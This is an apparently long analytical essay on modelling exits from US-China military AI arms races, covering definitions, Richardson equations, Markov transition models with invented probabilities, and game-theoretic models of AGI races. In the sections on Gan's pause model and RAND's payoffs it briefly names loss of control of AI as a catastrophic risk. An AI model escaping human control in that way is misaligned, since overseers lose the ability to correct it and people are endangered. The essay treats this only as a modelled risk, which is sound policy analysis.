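# Modelling exits from military AI arms races: scenario analysis, transition models and wargames

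## What counts as an arms race in military AI, and what counts as leaving one

Military artificial intelligence is AI that armed forces use in weapons and in planning, intelligence and command. Several states, chiefly the United States and China, are expanding their military AI while watching one another do the same, and many officials and analysts call this an arms race. Each state might be better off if all of them slowed down, but none can safely slow down alone. Researchers have looked for ways out using equations, game theory, computer simulations, scenario exercises and wargames. Their findings depend a good deal on how they define an arms race and what they count as leaving one.

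### What military AI covers

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI systems as those that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. The definition covers autonomous weapons, which find or attack targets with little human input. It also covers decision-support software that sorts intelligence and proposes plans, command systems that assign tasks to drones and units, and cyber tools that attack or defend computer networks.

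American plans from 2026 contain examples of each. The US Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests money to buy small aerial drones in bulk, including one-way attack drones. It also requests $4.5 billion for software that lets uncrewed systems work together, and for projects to automate parts of cyber operations and intelligence reporting. Several of the military's combatant commands already use planning software with AI features, according to Lackey's *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026). Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells the software.

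These systems differ in their autonomy, or how much they decide without a human. Several models measure it on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 in a study of undersea vehicles. *Modelling a race for autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a thesis written at the Dutch research institute TNO, describes three of the levels. At the lowest level, a human makes every decision and the computer offers no help. At level five, the computer carries out its own suggestions after a human approves them. At the highest level, the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

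Navies already go beyond level five in one narrow area. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 how this works on US warships. Once the crew switches on the automated mode of the ship's air defences, the system detects incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself, because humans would be too slow. A strict cap at level five would therefore forbid this automated mode, which armed forces have had since the 1980s.

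### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a competitive military build-up in which each side arms largely in response to the other. The standard examples are the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Wilmes and van Waas (2024), in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, use a stricter definition from a 1967 article by W. R. Caspary. It requires that the states feel militarily insecure, that arming burdens their economies, and that they hold grievances against each other, such as over territory, status or ideology. Wilmes's thesis applies these conditions to the United States and China. It cites the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when China could not deter an American show of force near its coast, as evidence of insecurity, and speeches by Xi Jinping against foreign dominance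 in Asia as evidence of grievance. Its evidence of economic burden is weaker, because the tariffs and export restrictions it cites are costs of the rivalry more than of arming. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the largest discretionary defence budget in American history in real terms, but puts it at only 3.22 per cent of GDP, well below the Cold War average. The committee was arguing for more money, but the percentage still makes it hard to say that the burden condition is met.

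Wilmes and van Waas needed a measurable definition for their simulation of two fictional nations, so they count an arms race whenever a nation's defence spending rises by more than 50 per cent in five years, or about 8.4 per cent a year, compounded. They credit the threshold to a 1985 article by Paul Diehl. Michael Wallace used a slightly higher threshold in a 1979 article. He took growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year as normal and placed arms races above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 25.

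The 50 per cent test is convenient but rather blunt. It covers the whole defence budget, so two states could race hard in AI within flat budgets and never meet it. It also counts spending unrelated to the rival. Lackey notes that the White House's emergency request to Congress in June 2026 included $21 billion to replace munitions after the war with Iran. That sum would count towards an "arms race" with any country. A rise in one nation's budget is also enough to meet the test, whereas Wallace required abnormal growth on both sides at once, caused by competition between them.

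The hardest part of identifying an arms race is establishing that each side is reacting to the other. *Arms Race Modeling* reports a statistical study of military spending in twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly propose as arms races. The study found that in most pairs the two sides' spending was independent. If reaction is hard to find even in long records of ordinary military budgets, a modeller should be slow to assume it for AI, where records barely exist.

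The security dilemma is the usual explanation of why states would react to each other's arming. When one state takes steps to protect itself, another feels less safe and arms in turn, which leaves the first feeling less safe than before. Wilmes breaks this into two feedback loops. Each loop would settle on its own, because a state that sees a gap fills it and stops. Together they escalate, because filling one side's gap opens the other's. Misjudgement can start the process even when there is no gap, since a state that overrates its rival buys weapons against an imagined threat, and the rival then has real weapons to respond to. AI makes misjudgement easier. Scharre told Rodriguez that tanks and aircraft can be counted, but that nobody has a good way, short of fighting, to learn whose swarming algorithm is better.

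In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre draws on the political scientist Charles Glaser to argue that arming in a security dilemma is sometimes rational even when the rival will respond, and that lowering a rival's security can strengthen deterrence. But arming can also leave both sides worse off, as Scharre illustrates with poison gas in the First World War. Germany pursued gas partly because it feared French work on it, and the result was more suffering on both sides and no significant advantage to either.

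### Is it an arms race at all?

Scharre argues that military AI is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and the spending is far too small. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of the total. In the 2025 interview Scharre put the share at about 1 per cent, citing a Bloomberg estimate then a couple of years old, and said the Pentagon's true priority was the F-35 fighter. He calls the contest an "adoption competition". American and Chinese forces can draw on AI of roughly the same quality, and a lead of six to twelve months between the two countries' best laboratories matters little to an army that takes five or ten years to adopt what those laboratories make.

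Others use the label without hesitation. A Lawfare article that disputes the race framing quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that military AI "is going to be a race" in which speed wins, and that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding imperfectly aligned systems. *Towards Responsible Autonomy*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, describes an accelerating AI arms race that compels countries to adopt autonomous systems. Neither statement is a measurement, but both matter because perceived insecurity is one of Caspary's conditions, and a minister who believes in a race will budget for it and cut testing to move faster. Scharre shares the worry about testing and cites the V-22 aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect that later caused a crash killing 19 people.

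Proposed US spending on military AI and autonomy has also risen since Scharre's estimates. The Department of War's request for fiscal year 2027 sets aside $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", about 7 per cent of a $1,450 billion total, with $53.6 billion of it for drones and $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure. This category is broader than the one Bloomberg measured (it includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones), so the 7 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier 1 per cent. The increase is still large. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that funding for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, though possibly for a single year. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*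 (2026) puts the whole request 42 per cent above the current year's budget, an increase that would nearly pass the five-year test in one year.

Congress has so far not agreed to the request. The $102.5 billion was part of a $350 billion block that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a separate budget procedure, but none of the congressional spending bills included that block, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026). The House bill would give the autonomous warfare group $1 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*. That is more than four times the group's current budget but less than a fiftieth of the request. Without the $350 billion, growth in the overall request falls to single figures. Lackey's complaint fits the adoption view rather well, because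 two White House directives of June 2026 ordered rapid military use of AI, yet the emergency request that followed contained no dedicated money for the software. Lackey acknowledges having a commercial interest in that money.

So in 2026 the American executive asked for sums on the scale of an arms race, and the legislature had not provided them. These figures are also all American, and one country's budget cannot show that two countries are reacting to each other. *AI and Arms Races*, from the think tank the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), finds little agreement on which statistics matter. It argues that profit drives AI competition and that the leading companies are not building weapons. But those companies are less separate from weapons work than this suggests, since Fujimoto and Benz list partnerships between them and defence contractors.

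The choice of label determines what a modeller includes. If military AI is an arms race, the quantities to track are budgets, weapons stocks and the speed at which each side responds, and an exit will appear as spending that levels off. If it is an adoption contest, the main thing to track is the delay between a civilian advance and its use in the field, along with testing, training and organisation, and spending might hardly change. Cutting off a rival's chips would also achieve less if a year's lead in the laboratory is worth as little as Scharre thinks.

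Scharre allows for a third possibility, an "arms race in speed", in which each side hands more decisions to machines because the other's machines are faster. That would be a race in the level of autonomy, which a budget test could miss. This version probably fits the security dilemma best, and it suggests that a model of military AI should include autonomy as a separate variable from spending.

### Exits and off-ramps

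An exit is a lasting move out of an arms race into slower, capped or ended competition. An off-ramp is a step, open to one or more sides, that makes an exit more likely. Wilmes and van Waas suggest mediation as an off-ramp, with a third party easing tension between two rivals so that each takes longer to respond to the other's purchases. In their simulation, slower responses were associated with fewer arms races. Any lasting slowdown in competition that followed the mediation would be an exit.

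Leaving a race is different from defusing a crisis. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false, and did not pass it on. He may have prevented a nuclear war, but the nuclear arms race continued. Circuit breakers, an often-discussed remedy for "flash wars", would not end a race either. Scharre uses that term for fighting between automated systems that escalates too fast for humans to follow. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices swing too violently. Scharre sees no good equivalent in war, but even a perfect one would only stop a particular escalation, and both sides could keep expanding their arsenals.

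Restraint is also different from defeat. A competition can end because both sides hold back or because one can no longer compete, and spending may follow the same pattern in either case. Three cases are hard to classify under these definitions.

An arms race can end when one side falls behind and gives up. In one of Wilmes's simulated runs, the stronger nation's systems reach more than twice the autonomy of the weaker nation's by the eighth year. The weaker nation keeps spending, but Wilmes comments that a real government would probably reconsider. If it gave up, the race would end, and if the race did not resume, this would count as an exit by defeat. Such exits should be counted separately because the loser's insecurity and grievances remain, giving it every reason to start again once it can afford to.

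Both sides could instead cap the quality of their systems and build more of them. Wilmes and van Waas tested a mutual cap at level five, and the share of runs with an arms race fell from 40 to 29 per cent. In the races that remained, the nations competed on numbers. The cap is an off-ramp, and in some runs it leads to an exit. If the build-up only moves from better machines to more machines, neither side has left the arms race, even though both are keeping their agreement.

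A pause that ends is harder to classify. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Its limits had held for years, and their expiry does not prove that a build-up has resumed. Whether such a treaty was an exit depends on how long a change must hold to count as "lasting". No figure is obviously right, but an analyst can at least state the one used. A five-year truce looks like an exit in a model that stops after five years and like an interruption in one that runs for thirty. A pause that leaves in place the insecurity and grievances that drove the race is better classed as an off-ramp unless it later proves lasting.

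### Four candidate exits and the methods that test them

Four proposals recur across the modelling literature. Strictly they are routes to an exit, and any of them can fail to arrive.

- **A cap on autonomy.** Rivals agree on a highest permitted level, often level five on the ten-level scale. Autonomy is hard to measure from outside, and civilian products can quickly turn into military ones.
- **Verified mutual restraint.** Rivals limit what they build or field, and each can check that the others comply. For a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors told a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one of identical appearance by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement for AI systems.
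- **Better communication and transparency.** States tell each other more about what they are developing and how they mean to use it. Such confidence-building measures reduce risk without agreed limits, so they can work where a treaty is out of reach, but they leave every side free to keep building.
- **Denying a rival the inputs it needs.** One state restricts another's access to chips, sensors, skilled people or funding. It can act without the rival's consent, which sets this proposal apart from the rest. If it works, the exit is closer to defeat than to restraint. Controls also leak: Wilmes and van Waas mention Dutch microchips that ended up in Iranian drones in Russian service.

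Whether a proposal "works" depends partly on the method used to assess it, because each family of methods has its own definition of success and leaves out different things. Fearon (2011) points out two such omissions in *Arming and Arms Races*. The classic equations of the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson contain no choices, so nobody in them can decide to stop. In models built on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, the players cannot use their weapons, so no attack can break a truce.

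| Family of method | How it works | What counts as an exit |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson equations | Each side's arming rises with the other's and falls with its own costs | Arming settles at a steady level |
| Transition models | A rivalry moves between conditions such as racing, restraint and war | A move into restraint that seldom reverses |
| Game theory | Each side picks its best reply to the other | Mutual restraint that neither side gains by abandoning alone |
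| System dynamics | A computer simulates stocks, delays and feedback, often under thousands of assumptions | Runs in which spending stays below a threshold |
| Scenario mapping | Analysts describe possible futures and work back to the decisions that separate them | A future without a race, and a believable path to it |
| Wargames and tabletop exercises | People play opposing sides, or talk a scenario through | Players agree to slow down, and keep to it while play lasts |
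| Language-model players | AI language models take the parts of states or leaders in a simulated crisis | Usually de-escalation, which may end the crisis and leave the race running |

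## Transition models: how a rivalry moves between racing and restraint

Researchers use two kinds of model to describe how an arms race changes from year to year. Richardson's equations track how much each side arms, and transition models track which condition the rivalry is in, such as racing, restraint or war.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who began to write the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. For two countries, A and B, with arms levels x and y, the equations are:

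dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is the rate at which A's arms grow or shrink. A adds arms in response to B's arms, and k measures how strongly it responds. A also cuts back because the arms it already has are a burden, and a measures this "fatigue". Finally, A's grievances against B lead it to add arms at a constant rate g, however many arms B has. In the second equation, l, b and h do the same for B. Some governments have followed rules much like this. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) gives the example of Britain before the First World War, which aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined.

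Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, that is, when ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving the two together gives the balance point:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

The countries settle at this point only if ab exceeds kl. If A gains one extra unit of arms, the level at which B is content rises by l/b, and B's rise lifts A's level by k/a times as much. After one full round, A's extra unit has produced a further kl/ab units. If that fraction is below one, the increases shrink each round and the disturbance dies away. If it is above one, both sides arm without limit. The usual test for linear equations gives the same condition. Departures from the balance point grow or shrink at rates λ that solve λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0, and both rates are negative only when ab is greater than kl. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between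 two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) describes ab as economic self-restraint and kl as mutual fear.

In a small example, two identical countries have fatigue coefficients a = b = 0.5 and grievance terms g = h = 1. If the reaction coefficients k and l are both 0.4, arms settle at 10 units each, where fatigue removes 5 units a year, reaction adds 4 and grievance adds 1. If k and l fall to 0.3, arms settle at 5 units each. If they rise to 0.6, reaction outweighs fatigue at every level and arms keep growing. Starting with no arms, each country then has about 17 units after ten years and 64 after twenty.

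The stable case can still look like a race for a long time. With k = l = 0.4 and a start from nothing, each country has 3.9 units after five years and 6.3 after ten. If x and y stand for military spending, spending rises by 61 per cent over the second five years. That meets the 50 per cent test that Wilmes and van Waas use, although the build-up is already slowing towards its limit. A stable balance may also be too high to tolerate. If A's reaction is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, ab only just exceeds kl, and the balance point is 110 units for A and 90 for B.

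### Which policies could change each term

A lever is a quantity in a model that a government could change through policy. Each of Richardson's terms is a possible lever, though they correspond only loosely to real policies.

| Term | Meaning | Policies that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| k and l | Reaction to the rival's arms | Transparency about programmes, so that neither side arms against an imagined threat; verified limits that make a matching build-up unnecessary |
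| a and b | Fatigue, or the burden of a country's own arms | Spending ceilings set by a legislature; export controls that make a rival's next system more expensive |
| g and h | Grievance | Settlement of disputes over territory or status; mediation |

These terms roughly match Caspary's three conditions for an arms race, which Wilmes and van Waas describe as a response to early modelling by Richardson.

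When the two countries are identical, the balance point simplifies to g/(a − k). In the example, arms would therefore fall from 10 to 5 if both countries cut reaction from 0.4 to 0.3, raised fatigue from 0.5 to 0.6, or halved grievance. But only reaction and fatigue affect whether arms settle at all. Reducing grievance, for example by resolving a territorial dispute, would lower a stable balance and slow a runaway race, but it would not stop such a race.

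Denying a rival inputs can raise its fatigue, which reduces arms, but also its grievance, which increases them. If export controls raise B's fatigue from 0.5 to 0.6, with reactions at 0.4, arms settle at 7.1 for A and 6.4 for B, down from 10 each. If the controls also double B's grievance, both countries return to 10. A government that counts only the chips it has withheld would miss the effect of grievance.

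A cap on autonomy fits the equations worst because it limits one quality of a weapon, whereas x and y each represent a single total. Tracking a shift from better machines to more machines would require a second variable.

Faria and Martynyuk also add a delay to the equations, so that each country responds to past arms levels, because intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory building take time. They prove that a long enough delay destroys a balance that would otherwise hold. Their formula corrects an earlier one by Hill, which had put the breaking point three times too high. In the example with k = l = 0.4, the limit is about 1.75 years. With a longer delay, the swings in arms levels grow instead of fading, because each side builds and cuts using out-of-date figures. Armed forces commonly take longer than 1.75 years to adopt new technology, but that limit depends on invented coefficients,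 and halving all of them would double it.

This is hard to reconcile with the simulation by Wilmes and van Waas, in which slower responses were associated with fewer arms races. The results probably differ because the two studies measure different things. Wilmes and van Waas look for a sharp rise in spending within five years, and a slower response spreads the rise over a longer period. Faria and Martynyuk ask whether a balance survives. Before recommending mediation to slow the rivals' responses, an analyst would need to know which of these effects is larger.

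### How the equations fared against the data

Richardson tested the equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially on both sides, as the unstable case predicts, and he took this as support for the equations. But many other processes produce exponential growth. Each country's arms industry might have pushed spending up for domestic reasons, or both sides might have been responding to a third party. Richardson also noted that some other conflicts had begun without an arms race.

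Later researchers estimated the coefficients directly, by checking whether one country's spending helps to predict the other's. The best case was India and Pakistan, whose spending showed a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction between 1962 and 1997. That pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both became nuclear powers. Dunne and Smith discuss this case in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*. Their survey, like most others, finds little evidence that Richardson equations are stable over time, which agrees with the study of twelve supposed arms races mentioned earlier.

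The estimates are also sensitive to the measure of spending, the exchange rate used to compare the two budgets, the number of years of delay allowed, and the other variables included. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) surveys these difficulties, including the role of expectations and whether the coefficients stay the same over time. Having so many choices makes the equations hard to refute, because a defender can blame a failed test on the measure or the time lag, and a researcher who keeps trying can usually find some combination that works. Unstable coefficients are a worse problem for anyone seeking an exit, since a policy meant to lower k requires k to stay stable long enough to be measured.

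Military AI is also hard to measure. Richardson never fixed what x and y stand for, and later users have used them for budgets, warships, warheads or even hostility. Budgets or drone counts would miss the quality of military AI software, which Scharre pointed out is hard for outsiders to judge.

### Objections to the equations, and replies

The main theoretical objection, made by Fearon, is that nobody in the equations makes a choice. Richardson admitted this, calling them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". If A alone lowers its reaction from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example, arms settle at 6.2 for A and 6.9 for B, so each side ends up at least 30 per cent below the original 10. But in the equations, B cannot see an opening and attack, or save its money for a sudden build-up. Those risks make states reluctant to slow down alone, and leaving them out makes restraint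 by one side look safe and effective.

One reply is that the equations can summarise strategy without describing it. Michael Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type from the choices of governments seeking the best outcome in a nuclear war. If careful planners respond to each other steadily, k is a fair summary of their behaviour, but only while their reasons stay the same. A new treaty or weapon may change those reasons. The breakdown between India and Pakistan may be an example.

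Dieter Senghaas objected to the whole idea of action and reaction. Research on how particular weapons came about persuaded him that a country's armament depends far more on its own policies and institutions than on a rival's moves. Richardson's defenders can include these domestic influences in the term g, but if g accounts for most of a country's armament, transparency between rivals will achieve little.

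Another objection, from Dagobert Brito and Intriligator, is that Richardson's equations assume each additional unit of military effort yields the same as the last or less, whereas some new technologies give increasing returns. With increasing returns there can be several balance points, and arms control might move two countries from one with high levels of arms to one with low levels, where both would stay. Software looks like such a technology, because it costs little to copy once it works. If so, the effects of a single hard push towards restraint could last, which Richardson's linear equations do not allow.

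Adding a third country to the equations can also make a stable rivalry unstable. In the example with reactions of 0.3, any two countries settle at 5 each. If a third identical country joins and each responds to both of the others, the combined reaction of 0.6 exceeds the fatigue of 0.5, and all three arm without limit. An agreement between the United States and China that looked stable in a two-country model could fail once Russia or India was included.

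Smith defends the equations modestly, comparing them to supply and demand curves, which help economists ask good questions even when the exact curves are unknown. Modellers have used the equations in this way. Forrester built them into a computer simulation of the nuclear race in 1984, and Wilmes and van Waas used his simulation as the starting point for theirs. But even with better estimates, the equations would leave out events that matter for finding exits. They include neither the war that Richardson thought could end an unchecked build-up, nor bankruptcy, which could also end it, nor a truce that holds for a few years and then collapses.

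### Racing, restraint, exit and war as separate states

A model with discrete states includes those events. The analyst lists the states a rivalry can be in and assigns a yearly probability to each possible move between them. If the probabilities depend only on the current state, the model is a Markov chain. The example below has four states, and all its numbers are invented.

| From | To restraint | To racing | To durable exit | To war | No change |
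|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 10% | – | – | 2% | 88% |
| Restraint | – | 20% | 15% | 0.5% | 64.5% |

Durable exit and war are final, so a rivalry that reaches either stays there. A rivalry now racing has a chance p of eventually reaching durable exit, and one now in restraint has a chance q. Each year 12 per cent of racing rivalries stop racing, and 10 of those 12 percentage points move to restraint, so p = (10/12)q. Each year 35.5 per cent of rivalries in restraint leave it, with 15 percentage points moving to durable exit and 20 returning to racing, so q = (15 + 20p)/35.5. Solving the two equations gives p of about 66 per cent and q of about 80 per cent.

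More than half of the periods of restraint in this example end in a return to racing, but exit is still the more likely final outcome because the rivals can try again. One failed agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether an exit is possible, as long as the failure does not make a second attempt less likely to succeed.

A government might try to double the yearly chance of entering restraint, halve the chance of relapse, or halve the risk of war while racing. The results are as follows.

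| Change | Eventual exit | Exit within 10 years | Exit within 20 years | Average time to exit, when it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 23% | 41% | 21 years |
| Entry into restraint doubled to 20% | 79% | 37% | 60% | 15 years |
| Relapse halved to 10% | 73% | 27% | 50% | 18 years |
| War risk while racing halved to 1% | 79% | 23% | 44% | 24 years |

Doubling entry into restraint and halving the war risk give the same eventual chance of restraint, because a race can end only in restraint or war and the outcome depends only on the odds between them. Those odds start at 10 to 2. Doubling entry makes them 20 to 2, and halving the war risk makes them 10 to 1, which is the same ratio. The two changes would have equal effects whatever the starting numbers.

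The time taken differs because the yearly chance of leaving the race differs. With entry doubled, 22 per cent of races end each year and the average spell of racing lasts about four and a half years. With the war risk halved, only 11 per cent end each year and the average spell lasts about nine years. Halving the war risk gives the rivals more time to reach restraint but does not raise their chance of reaching it in any given year.

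*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) offers a real policy that might lower the war risk. It considers an American lead in very powerful general AI, in which a rival might attack first to avoid domination. It suggests that giving adversaries more confidence that the United States would not dominate them might be enough to prevent such a war. In the invented example, a policy that halved the war risk would leave the ten-year chance of exit at 23 per cent. A government judging the policy by exits alone would call it a failure, even though it would cut the chance of war within those ten years from about 15 to 8 per cent.

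Calling an exit "durable" also assumes that the rivals never return to racing. If an exit had even a 1 per cent yearly chance of sliding back, war would be the only final state left, and every rivalry would reach it if the model ran for long enough. The percentages for eventual exit would then be meaningless, and an analyst would have to ask how likely the rivals are to be at peace and out of the race after, say, thirty years. That brings back the earlier question of how long a change must hold before it counts as lasting.

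### Memory and closing windows

In a simple Markov chain, the chance of each next move depends only on the present situation, not on what led to it. Two countries that have broken three agreements are as likely to reach a fourth as they were to reach the first, and a truce is as fragile in its tenth year as in its first month. But real rivals hold grudges, and inspectors who have worked together for a decade may trust each other more.

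The analyst can add memory to the model by adding states. For example, if one relapse permanently cuts the yearly chance of returning to restraint from 10 to 5 per cent, the chance of eventual exit falls from 66 to 59 per cent. *Polyscene* (2026), a scenario-planning study that is not about AI races, uses a similar rule. Relations between six countries move up and down a scale from tense to hostile to conflict, and a country can take the most violent action against another only after earlier coercion between the same two. Memory makes a model more believable, but the analyst has to estimate more probabilities for every extra state.

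Constant probabilities also imply that the opportunity for restraint never expires. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how it could expire during a pause in the development of the most capable general AI, in which military advantage is only one motive. Two countries stop improving their systems, but their computing power still doubles every six months. The country behind could use it to catch up in secret, which would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

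The other country has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time. As the time shrinks, deterring cheating requires more intensive, and therefore more expensive, monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to 31.8 months. If both countries also committed to the same verified safety research, it would come at 25.5 months. Doubling the cost of monitoring would rule out the agreement from the first day.

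A fixed 20 per cent chance of relapse cannot represent this, because in Gan's model the agreement weakens with age. It weakens because computing power grows, so a pause that also froze the rivals' stocks of chips would presumably slow or stop the decline. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, so the exact month should carry little weight, but the mechanism is more persuasive. A time limit also changes the choice between policies. In the invented example, doubling the chance of entering restraint and halving the war risk are equally likely to produce an exit when time is unlimited. If the opportunity for exit closed after twenty years, doubling entry would produce an exit in 60 per cent of cases and halving the war risk in 44 per cent.

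Gan's results also depend heavily on the final state. The danger in this model is a catastrophic failure or loss of control of AI, not war. A 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish developing its AI ends the danger for everyone. If the other country's programme carries on until it finishes too, the same pause leaves a 79 per cent chance.

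### Where the probabilities would come from

No model published in 2025 or 2026 appears to describe an AI rivalry as a set of discrete states with yearly probabilities of moving between them. Gan's model, which includes monthly risks and an agreement that expires, is among the closest. Most of the others are game-theory models, in which the players' choices determine movement between racing and restraint. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, for example, treats the American and Chinese race to general AI as a series of interactions.

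These games give some reason to doubt that stable probabilities exist. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A shared disaster becomes possible when the leading system gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone, and mutual racing is not. In between, both are equilibria. Two rivalries with the same technology and risks could then be in different states, and an analyst could not tell from measuring the technology how likely either was to switch. That would depend more on what each side expects of the other.

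*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about moving from racing to restraint. In its model of a race to general AI, the fear of being second leads both players to deploy systems even though they expect a net loss. On this account, voluntary pauses are unlikely to help because they don't change the players' incentives. In a state model, rivals might enter such pauses easily, but they would probably return to racing.

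Analysts cannot estimate the missing numbers from history either. Even with a hundred years of comparable racing, they would struggle to tell a 2 per cent yearly risk of war from a 1 per cent risk, because they would be comparing an expected two wars with an expected one. Military AI has a few years of records and perhaps one central rivalry. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which breaks the path to a great-power war into a chain of conditional probabilities, predicts that smaller conflicts will intensify arms-race dynamics. It describes the resulting rise in the risk of great-power war as plausible but uncertain, and possibly modest. Analysts also disagree about whether racing tends to lead to war or to stable deterrence.

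In the example, raising the yearly war risk while racing from 0.5 to 5 per cent cuts the chance of eventual exit from 87 to 45 per cent, with everything else unchanged. Nobody has evidence that would exclude either risk figure for AI, so a published chance of exit would mostly reflect the forecaster's guess about war. Comparisons between policies can be more reliable. Whatever the starting numbers, doubling the yearly chance of entering restraint raises the chance of eventual exit as much as halving the war risk does, and it leads to a faster exit. Both results assume that the yearly chances stay constant and do not depend on earlier events.

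## When incentives allow two rivals to hold back

A transition model needs a yearly chance that racing rivals will turn to restraint, which nobody can measure. Game theory starts instead from the rivals' incentives. The analyst lists each side's choices, puts a value on every combination, and looks for an equilibrium in which both hold back.

Most of the recent models concern a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Military advantage is only one of the prizes in that race, so the results apply to weapons programmes only where the payoffs are similar.

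### Two games that look alike

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard picture of an arms race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with two countries deciding whether to build a nuclear bomb. Building a bomb costs 1, and a country that gets one before its rival can take 2 from the rival. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds alone, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, there is a standoff and each loses 1. Each country does better by building, whether or not its rival does, so both build, although both would have preferred that neither did.

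In a coordination game, both sides like shared restraint best, but each will race if it expects its rival to race. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and a worse one in which both race. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this a "trust dilemma" and argue that a race to superintelligent AI is an example. In their view, states that put survival first should fear the race itself, because it raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI.

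The right policy depends on which game the rivals are playing. A promise to stop may be enough in a coordination game, provided both sides believe it, but in a prisoner's dilemma played once it is worthless unless something changes the payoffs.

### Earlier steps

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, covers both games with one set of payoffs. It builds on three lines of earlier work.

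The starting point is a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, several teams each decide once how much safety to give up for speed. A disaster is worth zero to everyone, and enmity, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a team minds another team winning. At full enmity, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Teams skimp on safety more when enmity is high, when there are more teams and, less obviously, when they know how far the others have got. Because no disaster can be worse than losing to a hated rival, fear of disaster does little to restrain teams in this model.

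*To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, replaces the single decision with a series of steps. At each step, a participant either takes safety precautions, which cost money and take time, or skips them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that a careless team is found out and sells nothing. Suppose skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. Against a careful rival, the careless team takes 60 per cent of the market instead of 50, so a one-in-six chance of discovery cancels the gain, ignoring the cost of the precautions. In 2021 Han's group studied rewards and sanctions that participants apply to one another, and Abraham and colleagues cite this work as showing that such incentives can promote cooperation.

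Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) modelled states that differ in capability and are unsure of each other's. The main lesson Abraham and colleagues draw from the paper is that changing what rivals know can also promote cooperation. Armstrong's result is a warning against openness, because a side that knows it is behind has a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before the other firm responds. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Both sides can hold back if each can check that the other is keeping its word, but an inspection that shows this will often also show who is ahead.

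### RAND's model of a single choice

In the RAND model, two countries each choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI cautiously or to accelerate by sacrificing some work on reducing risk. The first country to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. A cautious country facing an accelerating one wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger, which includes misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

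With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, one country's expected payoffs are:

| Its choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 58 − c |
| Accelerated | 82 − c | 70 − c |

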